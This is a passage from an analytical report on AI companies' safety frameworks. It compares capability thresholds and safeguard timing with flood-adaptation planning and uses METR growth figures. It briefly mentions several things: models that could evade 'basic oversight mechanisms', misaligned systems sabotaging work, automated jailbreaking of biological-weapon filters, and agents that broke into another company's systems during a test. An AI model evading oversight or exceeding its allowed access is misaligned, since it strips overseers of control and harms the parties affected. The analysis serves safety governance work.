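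Governments supported commitments based on conditions. On 21 May 2024, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* announced that the sixteen companies had promised to keep risks below set thresholds. The companies could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or by other factors such as the safeguards in place, as long as someone could assess whether a model had crossed it. They also promised to monitor how close their models were to the thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at the same summit to work on their own shared thresholds.

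The companies also accepted a deadline, agreeing to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives the results of a civil-society tracker. Six of the sixteen companies had fully met their commitments by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

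The companies that missed the deadline do not seem to have caught up quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies that December, and only ten of them were among the original sixteen. But outsiders could count the companies that had met the deadline more easily than they could have counted those keeping their models below their own thresholds.

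Saying that capability conditions displaced the fixed-length pause therefore overstates their effect. No government had adopted such a pause, so conditions did not replace it in official policy. Its supporters had largely abandoned the six-month version by September 2023, when Anthropic published the first scaling policy, mostly because of defects in the proposal itself. Conditions may well have displaced some of the support for an open-ended stop, as Leahy and Gabe feared, but nobody has measured how much.

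The Future of Life Institute later dropped the fixed period too. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. These conditions determine only when the ban would end, and it would begin without waiting for a test result.

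### How DAPP uses dates

DAPP planners define a tipping point by a condition and then estimate when that condition will occur, so they can use both a condition and a date. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) note in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* that a pathway map can have "time or changing conditions" along one axis.

For the town in the earlier example, the axis could show sea-level rise, with the estimated years for each scenario written underneath. When new climate projections come out, the planners change the years but not the dike's half-metre limit.

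An estimated date helps the town judge whether it has time to wait. Suppose the planners expect an action to fail in forty to sixty years, the range that Haasnoot and colleagues used as an example, and its replacement takes twenty years to build. Even in the worst case, the town has twenty years before construction must start, so it can keep watching the gauge. If new projections shorten the range to between fifteen and thirty-five years, the town may already be five years late. A condition without an estimated date would not have warned the planners, because the sea level at the gauge has not changed.

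These dates are estimates that planners expect to revise, whereas the date in a date-based proposal is an obligation. A safeguard schedule can sensibly use an estimate of when a danger might arrive to set a target date for having the protection ready. The letter, however, did not base the length of its six-month pause on when any capability would arrive or on how long the safety protocols would take.

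If-then commitments, as Karnofsky described them, started with a capability condition. Each company estimated for itself when that condition would be met and did not have to publish its forecast or schedule.

### The return of dates

Anthropic began publishing such a schedule in February 2026, in the same policy rewrite that weakened its promise to pause. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals in security, misuse prevention, alignment (making models behave as intended) and public policy, most of them with a target date. The company says these are public goals that it will grade openly, not hard commitments. It hopes the dates will push its departments to coordinate, as it believes the ASL-3 requirements did.

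The dates are linked to a capability. Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a forum commentary, also treats automated research as the key event behind the schedule. Anthropic's approach is much closer to DAPP than a bare threshold, because the company names a condition, estimates when it might arrive and prepares around that estimate. But it publishes only the early end of the range, so readers cannot tell how likely it thinks the early date is or how late the capability might come.

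Anthropic's broadest security goal, a long list of improvements to protect its models from theft and tampering, has a target date of 1 July 2027. If automated research arrives in early 2027, it will come months before that work is due, and the Roadmap has no rule for what to do in that case.

By October 2026, Anthropic had closed several dated goals. The table combines the Roadmap's log of changes with Anthropic's archive of former goals, *Previous goals*. The constitution in the last row is the document describing how the company wants its model Claude to behave.

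| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start of ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a highly isolated research environment | 15 May 2026, then 30 September 2026 | Broadly finished by the later date, with little work on physical security |
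| Automated search for jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
| Systematic checks of Claude against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved; retired on 19 October |

The jailbreak goal shows how a dated research target can work. In February 2026, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could build an automated system to match the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for getting past its filters against biological weapons. It compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of filters, making 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 and tied in the other, and it took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had described the test in advance, so readers could check the result against that description, although the company did the grading itself.

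The other rows show how easily a company can change dates it sets for itself. Anthropic moved the isolated-environment goal because it wanted staff to work on more urgent security improvements, which may have been the right decision. It retired the constitution goal after doing less testing with deliberately misaligned models than it had intended and dropping a routine check of its training data that was finding nothing new. When it finished the data report, it decided that another "date-bound goal" would not help. It gave its reasons each time, which is better than silence, but nothing in the arrangement stops a company from moving a date whenever it becomes inconvenient.

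Campaigns aimed at governments have also returned to fixed dates. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. This date is a deadline for adopting a set of limits. The Seoul commitments similarly gave companies a date for publishing their frameworks, after which they had to act on the thresholds in them.

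Anthropic's newest policy goal concerns the speed of AI development, which neither a fixed date nor a capability threshold controls directly. By 15 January 2027, the company plans to publish a proposal for how governments could target that speed, or explain why it decided against one. It worries that automated research could speed up progress until safety measures and governments can no longer keep up. The idea of limiting the pace of development is older than the scaling policies. The OpenAI remark quoted in the 2023 letter was partly about limiting the growth of computing power, and in October 2023 Christiano suggested that governments might slow the growth of training runs to give society time to adapt.

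## Thresholds, tipping points, signposts and triggers

Suppose the town with the dike passes a by-law requiring a higher dike to be in place once the sea has risen by 40 centimetres. To judge whether that figure is sensible, a resident has to know what it represents. It might be the rise at which the old dike stops giving enough protection, the rise at which builders have to start work, or just a round number the council settled on. The same question applies to AI companies' capability thresholds, and the companies often don't answer it in their policies.

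### Four notions at the dike

An adaptation tipping point is the condition under which an action no longer meets the plan's objective, so it depends on both the action and the objective. For the town's present dike, the tipping point is a sea-level rise of 50 centimetres. If residents decide to tolerate fewer floods, it drops below 50 centimetres, even though neither the sea nor the dike has changed.

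Planners demonstrate DAPP on an invented river, the Waas, where low water stops boats for an average of 29 days a year. One possible objective is to keep stoppages below 2 percent of the year, or about seven days. A policy might then count as a failure if stoppages exceed that target for several years in a row, regardless of rainfall or water level.

A signpost is information that people track to learn whether the plan still works. The town's objective concerns floods, but the town tracks the sea level because floods are too rare to learn much by counting them.

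A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a prepared action must start, here perhaps 30 centimetres on the gauge. If building took longer, the town would need a lower trigger, but the old dike would still fail at 50 centimetres.

The 40 centimetres in the by-law is a written threshold, which exists only because the council voted for it. The council could have set it at the tipping point or the trigger, but did neither. The by-law requires the new dike to be finished slightly before the old one fails, but doesn't specify when construction must start.

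A capability threshold is also a written level. The table compares the town's position with that of a company that offers an AI model with ordinary protections and wants to avoid making a biological attack by a novice significantly more likely.

| Notion | The town | The AI company | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping point | At 50 cm, the old dike stops meeting the flood target | At some level of ability, ordinary protections stop keeping the risk acceptable | A different safeguard or objective |
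| Signpost | Sea level at the gauge | Results of biology tests | A better way of measuring |
| Trigger | 30 cm on the gauge | The test result at which work on stronger safeguards must start | A longer or shorter lead time |
| Written threshold | 40 cm in the by-law | The ability described in the company's policy | A decision to amend the policy |

Companies tend to conflate tipping points with triggers. In its summary of the published policies, METR defines capability thresholds as levels that "would pose severe risk and require new robust mitigations". This definition seems to combine a tipping point, where risk becomes severe, with a trigger, where new safeguards are required. The two could be at the same capability level only if a company could install its safeguards instantly and measure its models perfectly.

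The word "tripwire" has the same ambiguity. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) says that tripwires would trigger the need for costly safeguards, but also that companies commit to having the safeguards ready by the time a model crosses one. On the second description, a tripwire is a deadline, so a company that started work only when a model reached it would be late.

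### What the tipping point belongs to

In DAPP, a tipping point is reached when a dike or a policy fails, whereas most AI frameworks set their thresholds at a level of model capability. When a model reaches that level, whatever had been keeping the risk acceptable has failed, but the frameworks seldom specify what that was.

Before a model reaches its first threshold, the case for its safety seems to rest largely on its limited capabilities. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model below all its levels as an acceptable risk because the model should lack the abilities to cause serious harm. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the argument that a misaligned system will not carry out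 sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations".

All three companies, then, have relied on their models' inability to do much damage, as a flood plan relies on a dike. The policy that reaches its tipping point is that of releasing models with ordinary protections because of this inability.

Described this way, a first capability threshold fits the planners' definition quite well. But once a company has added filters and better security, these safeguards serve as its dike and have tipping points of their own. Someone may discover a jailbreak that defeats the filters on a model whose abilities have not changed for months, or a better-funded group of thieves may start targeting the weights. Neither event moves the model closer to the next capability threshold, so capability tests would miss both, just as a sea-level gauge would not show that the town's dike was sinking.

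The companies have partial answers. For each safeguard it selects, OpenAI chooses a way to measure how well the safeguard works and an "efficacy threshold". It also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Google may update its estimate of the remaining risk when it learns of incidents after release. It also repeats its full assessment of a model when a new version is more capable in a way that could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. Repeating the assessment is close to what planners do, because the company is checking whether its justification still holds.

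In a few places, companies do name the safeguard that would fail. Google has a level for models with enough situational awareness and stealth to get around "basic oversight mechanisms". At that point the company can no longer rule out that a model would significantly undermine human control, so basic oversight has reached its tipping point. OpenAI defines its Critical level for AI self-improvement only in terms of the model and the speed of research, but in describing the associated risk it explains that progress could become so fast that its "current oversight practices are insufficient" to find and deal with new dangers.

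A threshold can reasonably leave out the safeguard. Outsiders can then test models from several companies against the same description of an ability without knowing each company's security, and a company can't avoid the threshold by claiming that its safeguards are unusually good. But such a threshold doesn't show when a safeguard has stopped working, so a policy also needs to state when each safeguard would no longer be good enough.

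### How the three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's current wording dates from July 2026, Google's from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its April 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it announced plans to revise the framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have a threshold for help with biological weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats. It reaches Google's threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected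 harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Google's wording is the closest to a tipping point because it includes the outcome the company wants to prevent. It is also the hardest to test, because an evaluator would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do, as well as what the model could teach them. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly describe what the model enables a person to do, which an evaluator can at least approximate in a trial. But they use words like "significantly" and "meaningful", so the evaluator still has to decide how much help is enough to cross the threshold.

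The policies also contain terms for some of the other notions, as the next table shows.

| Company | Term or rule | Nearest notion |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Early warning evaluations, which measure dangerous abilities | Signpost |
| Google | Alert threshold, somewhat below a critical level | Trigger |
| Google | Critical capability level | Capability threshold, defined partly by harm |
| OpenAI | Indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand for an automated test | Trigger for a review |
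| OpenAI | Work on safeguards starts when a model "appears likely" to cross a level | Trigger without a value |
| OpenAI | Efficacy threshold for a safeguard | Tipping point |
| Anthropic | Table of capability and usage thresholds | Capability threshold |
| Anthropic | Checkpoint for autonomous abilities, introduced in 2024 | Trigger for testing and preparation |

Google separates these notions most clearly. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind (2024) already planned tests to give warning before a model reached a critical level. The alert thresholds now flag models that might reach such a level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response, which usually includes safeguards. If they find that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may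 move the alert threshold instead. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development.

Google may wait until a model reaches a capability level before choosing safeguards. An alert threshold without a prepared response resembles the signposts in the original Army method, though it still gives staff time to decide how to respond.

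At OpenAI, a score that reaches an indicative threshold means the model may have crossed a capability threshold, and leads to a review by an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The committee weighs all the evidence and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. OpenAI also promises to begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. That is closer to what planners mean by a trigger, although OpenAI has not specified how likely.

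In October 2024, Anthropic turned a threshold into something like a trigger. Its first policy would have automatically required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep operating without human help. Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind would not need ASL-3 protections at that level.

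A model reaches one of Google's levels for automated AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. The pace of progress is the signpost, and a substantial acceleration is the written threshold at which stronger security is required. That acceleration is also the danger, and it is already under way by the time anyone can observe it, so acting in time depends on the alert threshold that comes before it.

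OpenAI sets two indicators for its Critical level of self-improvement, either of which is enough. The leading indicator, the only one that could give much warning, is a research agent with superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

Anthropic's threshold can also be met in either of two ways. One is that its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is that the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible main cause. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic could in principle act before the acceleration happened. But it revised the wording in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

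### When the tests stop giving an answer

These distinctions matter most when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its work on biological risk. Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

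The signpost had stopped being informative. The town would be in a similar position if the float in its gauge jammed at 35 centimetres. People would know that the sea had risen at least that far, but not whether it was about to come over the dike.

In late 2024, Karnofsky anticipated that easy tests would stop being informative once models passed them, so he proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use for decisions. For a weapons tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

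A model that passed even that test might still be unable to help with a real attack, since a controlled trial differs from real conditions. But there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks one should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act on that assumption.

Better tests would remove only part of the ambiguity. They would help evaluators find out what a model can do, but they would do much less to settle disagreements about whether a known capability amounts to "significantly" helping a novice. Anthropic mainly blames the immature science of evaluation, but it also found the thresholds themselves more ambiguous than it had expected. The thresholds therefore also need clearer wording.

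### Acting without proof

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its models had crossed the threshold for them. In the policy then in force, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy "models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Read on its own, this promise could suggest that the company needed to establish the capability before activating the safeguards.

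However, since October 2024 Anthropic had required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If a model passed the easy tests, that case became weaker, even if the model had not crossed a threshold. Being unable to make the case was therefore a reason to act, and in practice it worked as a trigger.

OpenAI has acted on similar doubts. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it was already describing the safeguards and outside testing it was preparing. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. A company can treat a model as High and apply the matching safeguards without claiming to have shown that the model belongs there.

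The best-documented case is OpenAI's model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for its monitoring at roughly 20 percent of that used to run the monitored models.

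Testers settled the question within 25 days. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

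The doubt was a correct warning in this case, but it does not explain all of the caution. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI also responded to the doubt more mildly than its framework called for with a confirmed Critical model. The framework called for halting further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but in August some work on Astra continued under the new controls.

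The purpose of a trigger, as the planners define it, is to prompt action before there is proof. The old dike still works when the gauge shows 30 centimetres, but a resident who refused to pay for a higher one until the old one failed would be flooded. Likewise, a company that waits to prove that its model has crossed a threshold will be late unless its safeguards are already working, so Anthropic and OpenAI were right not to wait.

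Neither company had fixed beforehand how much doubt was enough. "Cannot rule out" could describe a 5 or a 60 percent chance. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI should have reached that conclusion about Astra a month earlier, and a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to reach it late. Anthropic's rule was better in this respect because it required staff to show that a model was far from the threshold, although the company's own staff also judged whether they had shown it.

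Acting on doubt also brings false alarms. These are tolerable when the safeguards impose a light burden, and Anthropic considered the burden of ASL-3 reasonable. Even so, OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyberdefense. If every strong new model raises the same doubt, a company can keep its filters on permanently, but a permanent pause would end its business. Doubt therefore seems a good trigger for further tests, preparation and measures the company can later relax. A long halt needs either stronger evidence or an explicit agreement beforehand that doubt is enough.

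### Asking others to act

A company can decide for itself to accept the consequences of a false alarm, but asking competitors and governments to do the same is harder. Anthropic said its thresholds had not moved others to act partly because its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

This is a serious reply to the defence of acting on doubt, because the most demanding safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could act on doubt when it installed filters itself, but doubt may not be enough to obtain the outside help a company would need at higher levels.

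Planners would try to agree on the trigger before anyone had to pay. If several towns share the cost of a barrier and have all accepted 30 centimetres as the signal to start, they can act on the gauge reading without having to prove that a dike is about to fail. AI companies and governments could similarly agree that a developer's inability to show a safe distance from a threshold is itself a reason for joint action. Someone would still have to judge whether the developer had shown it. Anthropic recognises that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide.

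Clearer evidence might not have been enough either. Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, which would have remained even if the biology results had been conclusive. But a company can ask for some kinds of help while it is still unsure. When OpenAI disclosed its doubts about Astra, it said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test the model, which is a much smaller request than asking competitors to stop.

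How strong a case a company can make to outsiders also depends on the type of danger. Experts can safely test a cyberattack on their own computers, but they can't safely test a biological weapon. A company is therefore likely to have more trouble convincing outsiders about biology than about hacking, even when it is equally worried about both.

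## How early a trigger must fire

The town's trigger for a new dike is 30 centimetres on the gauge, 20 centimetres below the level at which the old dike stops being good enough. This buffer has to cover any error in the gauge and the rise in the water during the lead time, from the decision to build until the new dike works. The sea rises by a few millimetres a year, while some measures of AI capability have been doubling every few months.

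### Signals and triggers on the New Zealand coast

Planners often add a warning, called a signal, before the trigger. When the signal appears, they start planning and consult the people affected. At the trigger, they commit to the next action. In *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018) worked out signals and triggers for six sites on the New Zealand coast.

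They began with the tipping point, which they call an adaptation threshold. In their example, the threshold is reached when a storm tide that now comes about once a century comes five times in ten years. After five such floods it would be too late to prepare, so they used smaller ones as warnings. Their trigger is five storm tides in ten years of a height that now has a 5 percent chance of occurring in any year. Their signal is five in ten years of a height that now has an 18 percent chance. A rising sea makes tides of every height more frequent, and people can count the small ones long before the large ones become common.

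Stephens and colleagues combined tide records with projections of sea-level rise. Across all the sites and three scenarios, the median ten-year period for the signal starts in 2030, for the trigger in 2043 and for the tipping point in 2054. That would leave about thirteen years to prepare between the signal and the trigger, and about eleven to act between the trigger and the tipping point.

The ranges around these medians overlap. Stephens and colleagues had high confidence (80 percent) that the signal would come before the tipping point, but only medium confidence (50 percent) that the trigger would. A more cautious trigger could easily come decades too early. They concluded that the timing could not be decided from water levels alone, and suggested also watching for social and economic signs, such as insurers withdrawing cover.

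The New Zealand figures also worked badly elsewhere. In Zanzibar, tides account for most of the variation in sea level, and rare water levels are only slightly higher than ordinary ones. A small rise in sea level makes them common, so the signal, trigger and tipping point come close together. In Galveston, Texas, storm surges reach far above the normal tide, and the New Zealand tipping point is unlikely to be reached before 2200. An AI company that copied its trigger from another company, or from another kind of risk, could end up with one that fits just as badly.

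### A formula for the trigger

Suppose the sea rises 5 millimetres a year and the town's storm barrier takes twenty years to build, so the water rises 10 centimetres during construction. The raised dike fails at one metre of sea level rise, so the town has to start work on the barrier by 90 centimetres. If the sea started rising twice as fast, the town would need a margin of 20 centimetres. A cautious council could reasonably allow for that by starting at 80 centimetres.

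Now suppose a measured AI capability doubles every *d* months, and a developer needs *L* months to test a model and get the safeguards working. During those months the capability doubles *L/d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). To be no higher than the threshold at the end, it can be no higher at the start than:

trigger = threshold × 2^(−L/d)

If the tests might understate the capability, the developer has to divide the result by the size of the possible error. The next table uses invented figures, with *L* at 14 months.

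| Capability doubles every | Trigger, as a share of the threshold | Trigger if tests may read half the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 months | about 9% | about 4% |

The town must set its trigger 5 millimetres lower for each extra year of building, while the developer must halve its trigger for each extra doubling time of delay.

A wrong growth rate can also make the trigger fire too late. Suppose the developer assumes a doubling time of seven months and sets the trigger at 25 percent of the threshold, but the capability doubles every four months. It will reach the threshold after eight months, when the safeguards still need six more months of work. By the time they are ready, the developer's newest model could be at almost three times the threshold.

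### Measured growth rates

The best-known published measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The hypothetical doubling times of seven and four months are close to the first two. At the fastest rate, a developer that needed 14 months' notice would have to set its trigger at about 4 percent of the threshold, before allowing for error.

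*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a separate analysis with its own tasks, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months from 2023 to early 2026. In November 2026, METR published results on much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

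The level of capability is harder to estimate than its growth. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the WeirdML estimate was about 38 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The invented error factor of two is therefore realistic.

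Such an error matters only if the developer defines the threshold independently of the test. If the threshold is a score on the same test, an error that multiplies every score by the same factor cancels out. But the developer then has to show that the danger begins at that score, so the uncertainty is now about where to set the threshold.

### What the formula assumes

The formula needs a scale on which capability can double. Time horizons provide one for software tasks, but some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger at 10 percent of the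 threshold would give different amounts of warning depending on where the threshold is on the scale.

A threshold such as "significantly" helping a novice with biological weapons has no comparable scale. A developer can still use the formula to think about timing, but can't measure 9 percent of "significant" help.

The growth rate also depends on what one measures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google released about real work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest. A developer that used the slower measure could set a later trigger. That might be reasonable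 for a danger that depends on messy, long-running projects, but less so for hacking, where a model can often check whether an attack has worked.

The assumption of steady growth is just as doubtful, because capability rises in steps as new models are released. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such step. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. At a doubling time of 131 days, that increase should have taken more than five months. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too conservative.

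If a developer had set its trigger at half its threshold, a step like this could have taken its models from below the trigger to above the threshold between two tests. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the biggest plausible jump between tests, however quickly the developer can install its safeguards. Even a jump that stops short of the threshold leaves the developer less time than the trigger was supposed to provide.

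A jump is also hard to tell from a measurement error. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the real increase over Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere from negligible to more than tenfold.

### Time lost in testing

*L* includes the time it takes to find out that a model has reached the trigger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts a single evaluation at one to two weeks at least. The runs should take about a day, but staff must first set up the model, and afterwards repair broken tasks and check whether the model cheated. METR skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all.

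Anthropic found that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that stronger models come out before they finish. Suppose a trial takes six months (an invented figure) and capability doubles every 131 days. By the end, the newest models could be about 2.6 times as capable as the one tested. A reassuring result would then be weak evidence about the newest models, and an alarming one would come six months late.

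A slow study may still help calibrate a fast test. If researchers run both on the same model, they learn which score on the fast test corresponds to real help in the laboratory, and they can then check later models against that score within days. This works only while the fast test still distinguishes between models, and Anthropic's models had already passed most of the company's quick biology tests.

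Tests of software and research skills have the same problem. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Suppose a company set its threshold at tasks that take an expert 160 hours, roughly a month's work. If it needed 14 months to prepare, and the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every 131 days, its trigger would be about 17 hours, just beyond what METR could reliably measure. The longer tasks in METR's November update should help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

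### The companies' buffers

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level at which its tests would give a warning and the level that worried it. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

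The sixfold buffer before the dangerous level could shrink to a factor of about 1.5 between tests, because a model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test could have almost four times the effective compute by the next. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rate invented for illustration, the full buffer would last about nine months and the remaining factor of 1.5 about two.

Anthropic intended the two-month buffer for finishing tests while training could continue. Two months might be enough for that, but it would not be enough to build difficult safeguards. If those weren't ready, Anthropic promised to pause training.

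A developer can stop training its models while it builds safeguards, whereas a town can't stop the sea while it builds a dike. A firm promise to pause thus allows a much smaller buffer, which has to cover only the tests and any jump in capability between them. But the longer the safeguards take, the more the developer loses by pausing, and competitors may keep going. Anthropic has since replaced this policy and weakened its promise to pause. Without a firm promise, a developer needs a buffer that covers all the time it takes to build the safeguards, or it will have a dangerous model before they are ready.

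In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned for its early warning tests to provide a buffer that covered the gap between rounds. The alert thresholds in Google's current framework have the same purpose, and Google may move them or test more often if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

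Google thus allows for the growth rate, which is one half of the formula. But it doesn't give the buffer's size, and it bases the buffer on the time between assessments, not the time needed to put safeguards in place. This difference is minor for a filter that engineers can install in a few weeks, but it matters much more for physical security.

### Safeguards that take years

RAND's highest security level for model weights, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. In its 2024 study, RAND warned that if AI advanced rapidly over the next few years, adequate security would need investments "starting today". Companies need secure buildings, specialised hardware and staff who know how to run them, and they can't add these at short notice.

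The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, is trying to shorten the wait. Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, said in the talk *Security* that the group aims to make SL5 an option for American AI companies within three years. It also wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. Nobody has yet shown that either target is achievable.

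The table applies the formula to both targets and to the invented figure of 14 months. It uses METR's three growth rates and makes no allowance for error. METR's software tasks are only a stand-in for whichever capability would make SL5 necessary.

| Time needed | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53% | 38% | 24% |
| 14 months | 22% | 10% | 4% |
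| 36 months | 2% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

A trigger is almost useless if the response takes three years to prepare. For a threshold of 160 hours and a doubling time of 131 days, the trigger would have to be set at a time horizon of about half an hour. METR puts Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, at about an hour. A company that waited for this trigger would already be late, so it should start the work immediately. Dewar's test for the Army leads to the same conclusion, because the warning time would be shorter than the time needed to act.

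Once the slow work is done, only the six months of activation remain. The trigger then rises to between 24 and 53 percent of the threshold, a level that a test could plausibly detect.

Some protection may be available sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes sites that companies could build today, with proven technology, to run finished models. Their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most ordinary services, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could use such a site to keep a dangerous model in limited service, but would still need to protect the places where it trains its next model.

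Lead times also differ between companies. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, passes on a concern that an AI developer with fewer than 30 employees might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security. If regulators gave every developer the same trigger, it could be early enough for Google but far too late for a start-up.

### False alarms

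One objection to such early triggers is that many alarms will be false. At 4 percent of the threshold, a model is still far from dangerous, and growth may slow before any model reaches the threshold. If a company stops work several times for false alarms, its staff and investors will trust the next warning less, and governments may too. The company will also be tempted to raise the trigger.

A false alarm could delay training under Anthropic's first policy. If a test gave a warning and the security measures were not ready, training would stop while staff studied the risk. If they found the test had been too cautious, they would have to design new tests and amend the policy before training could resume.

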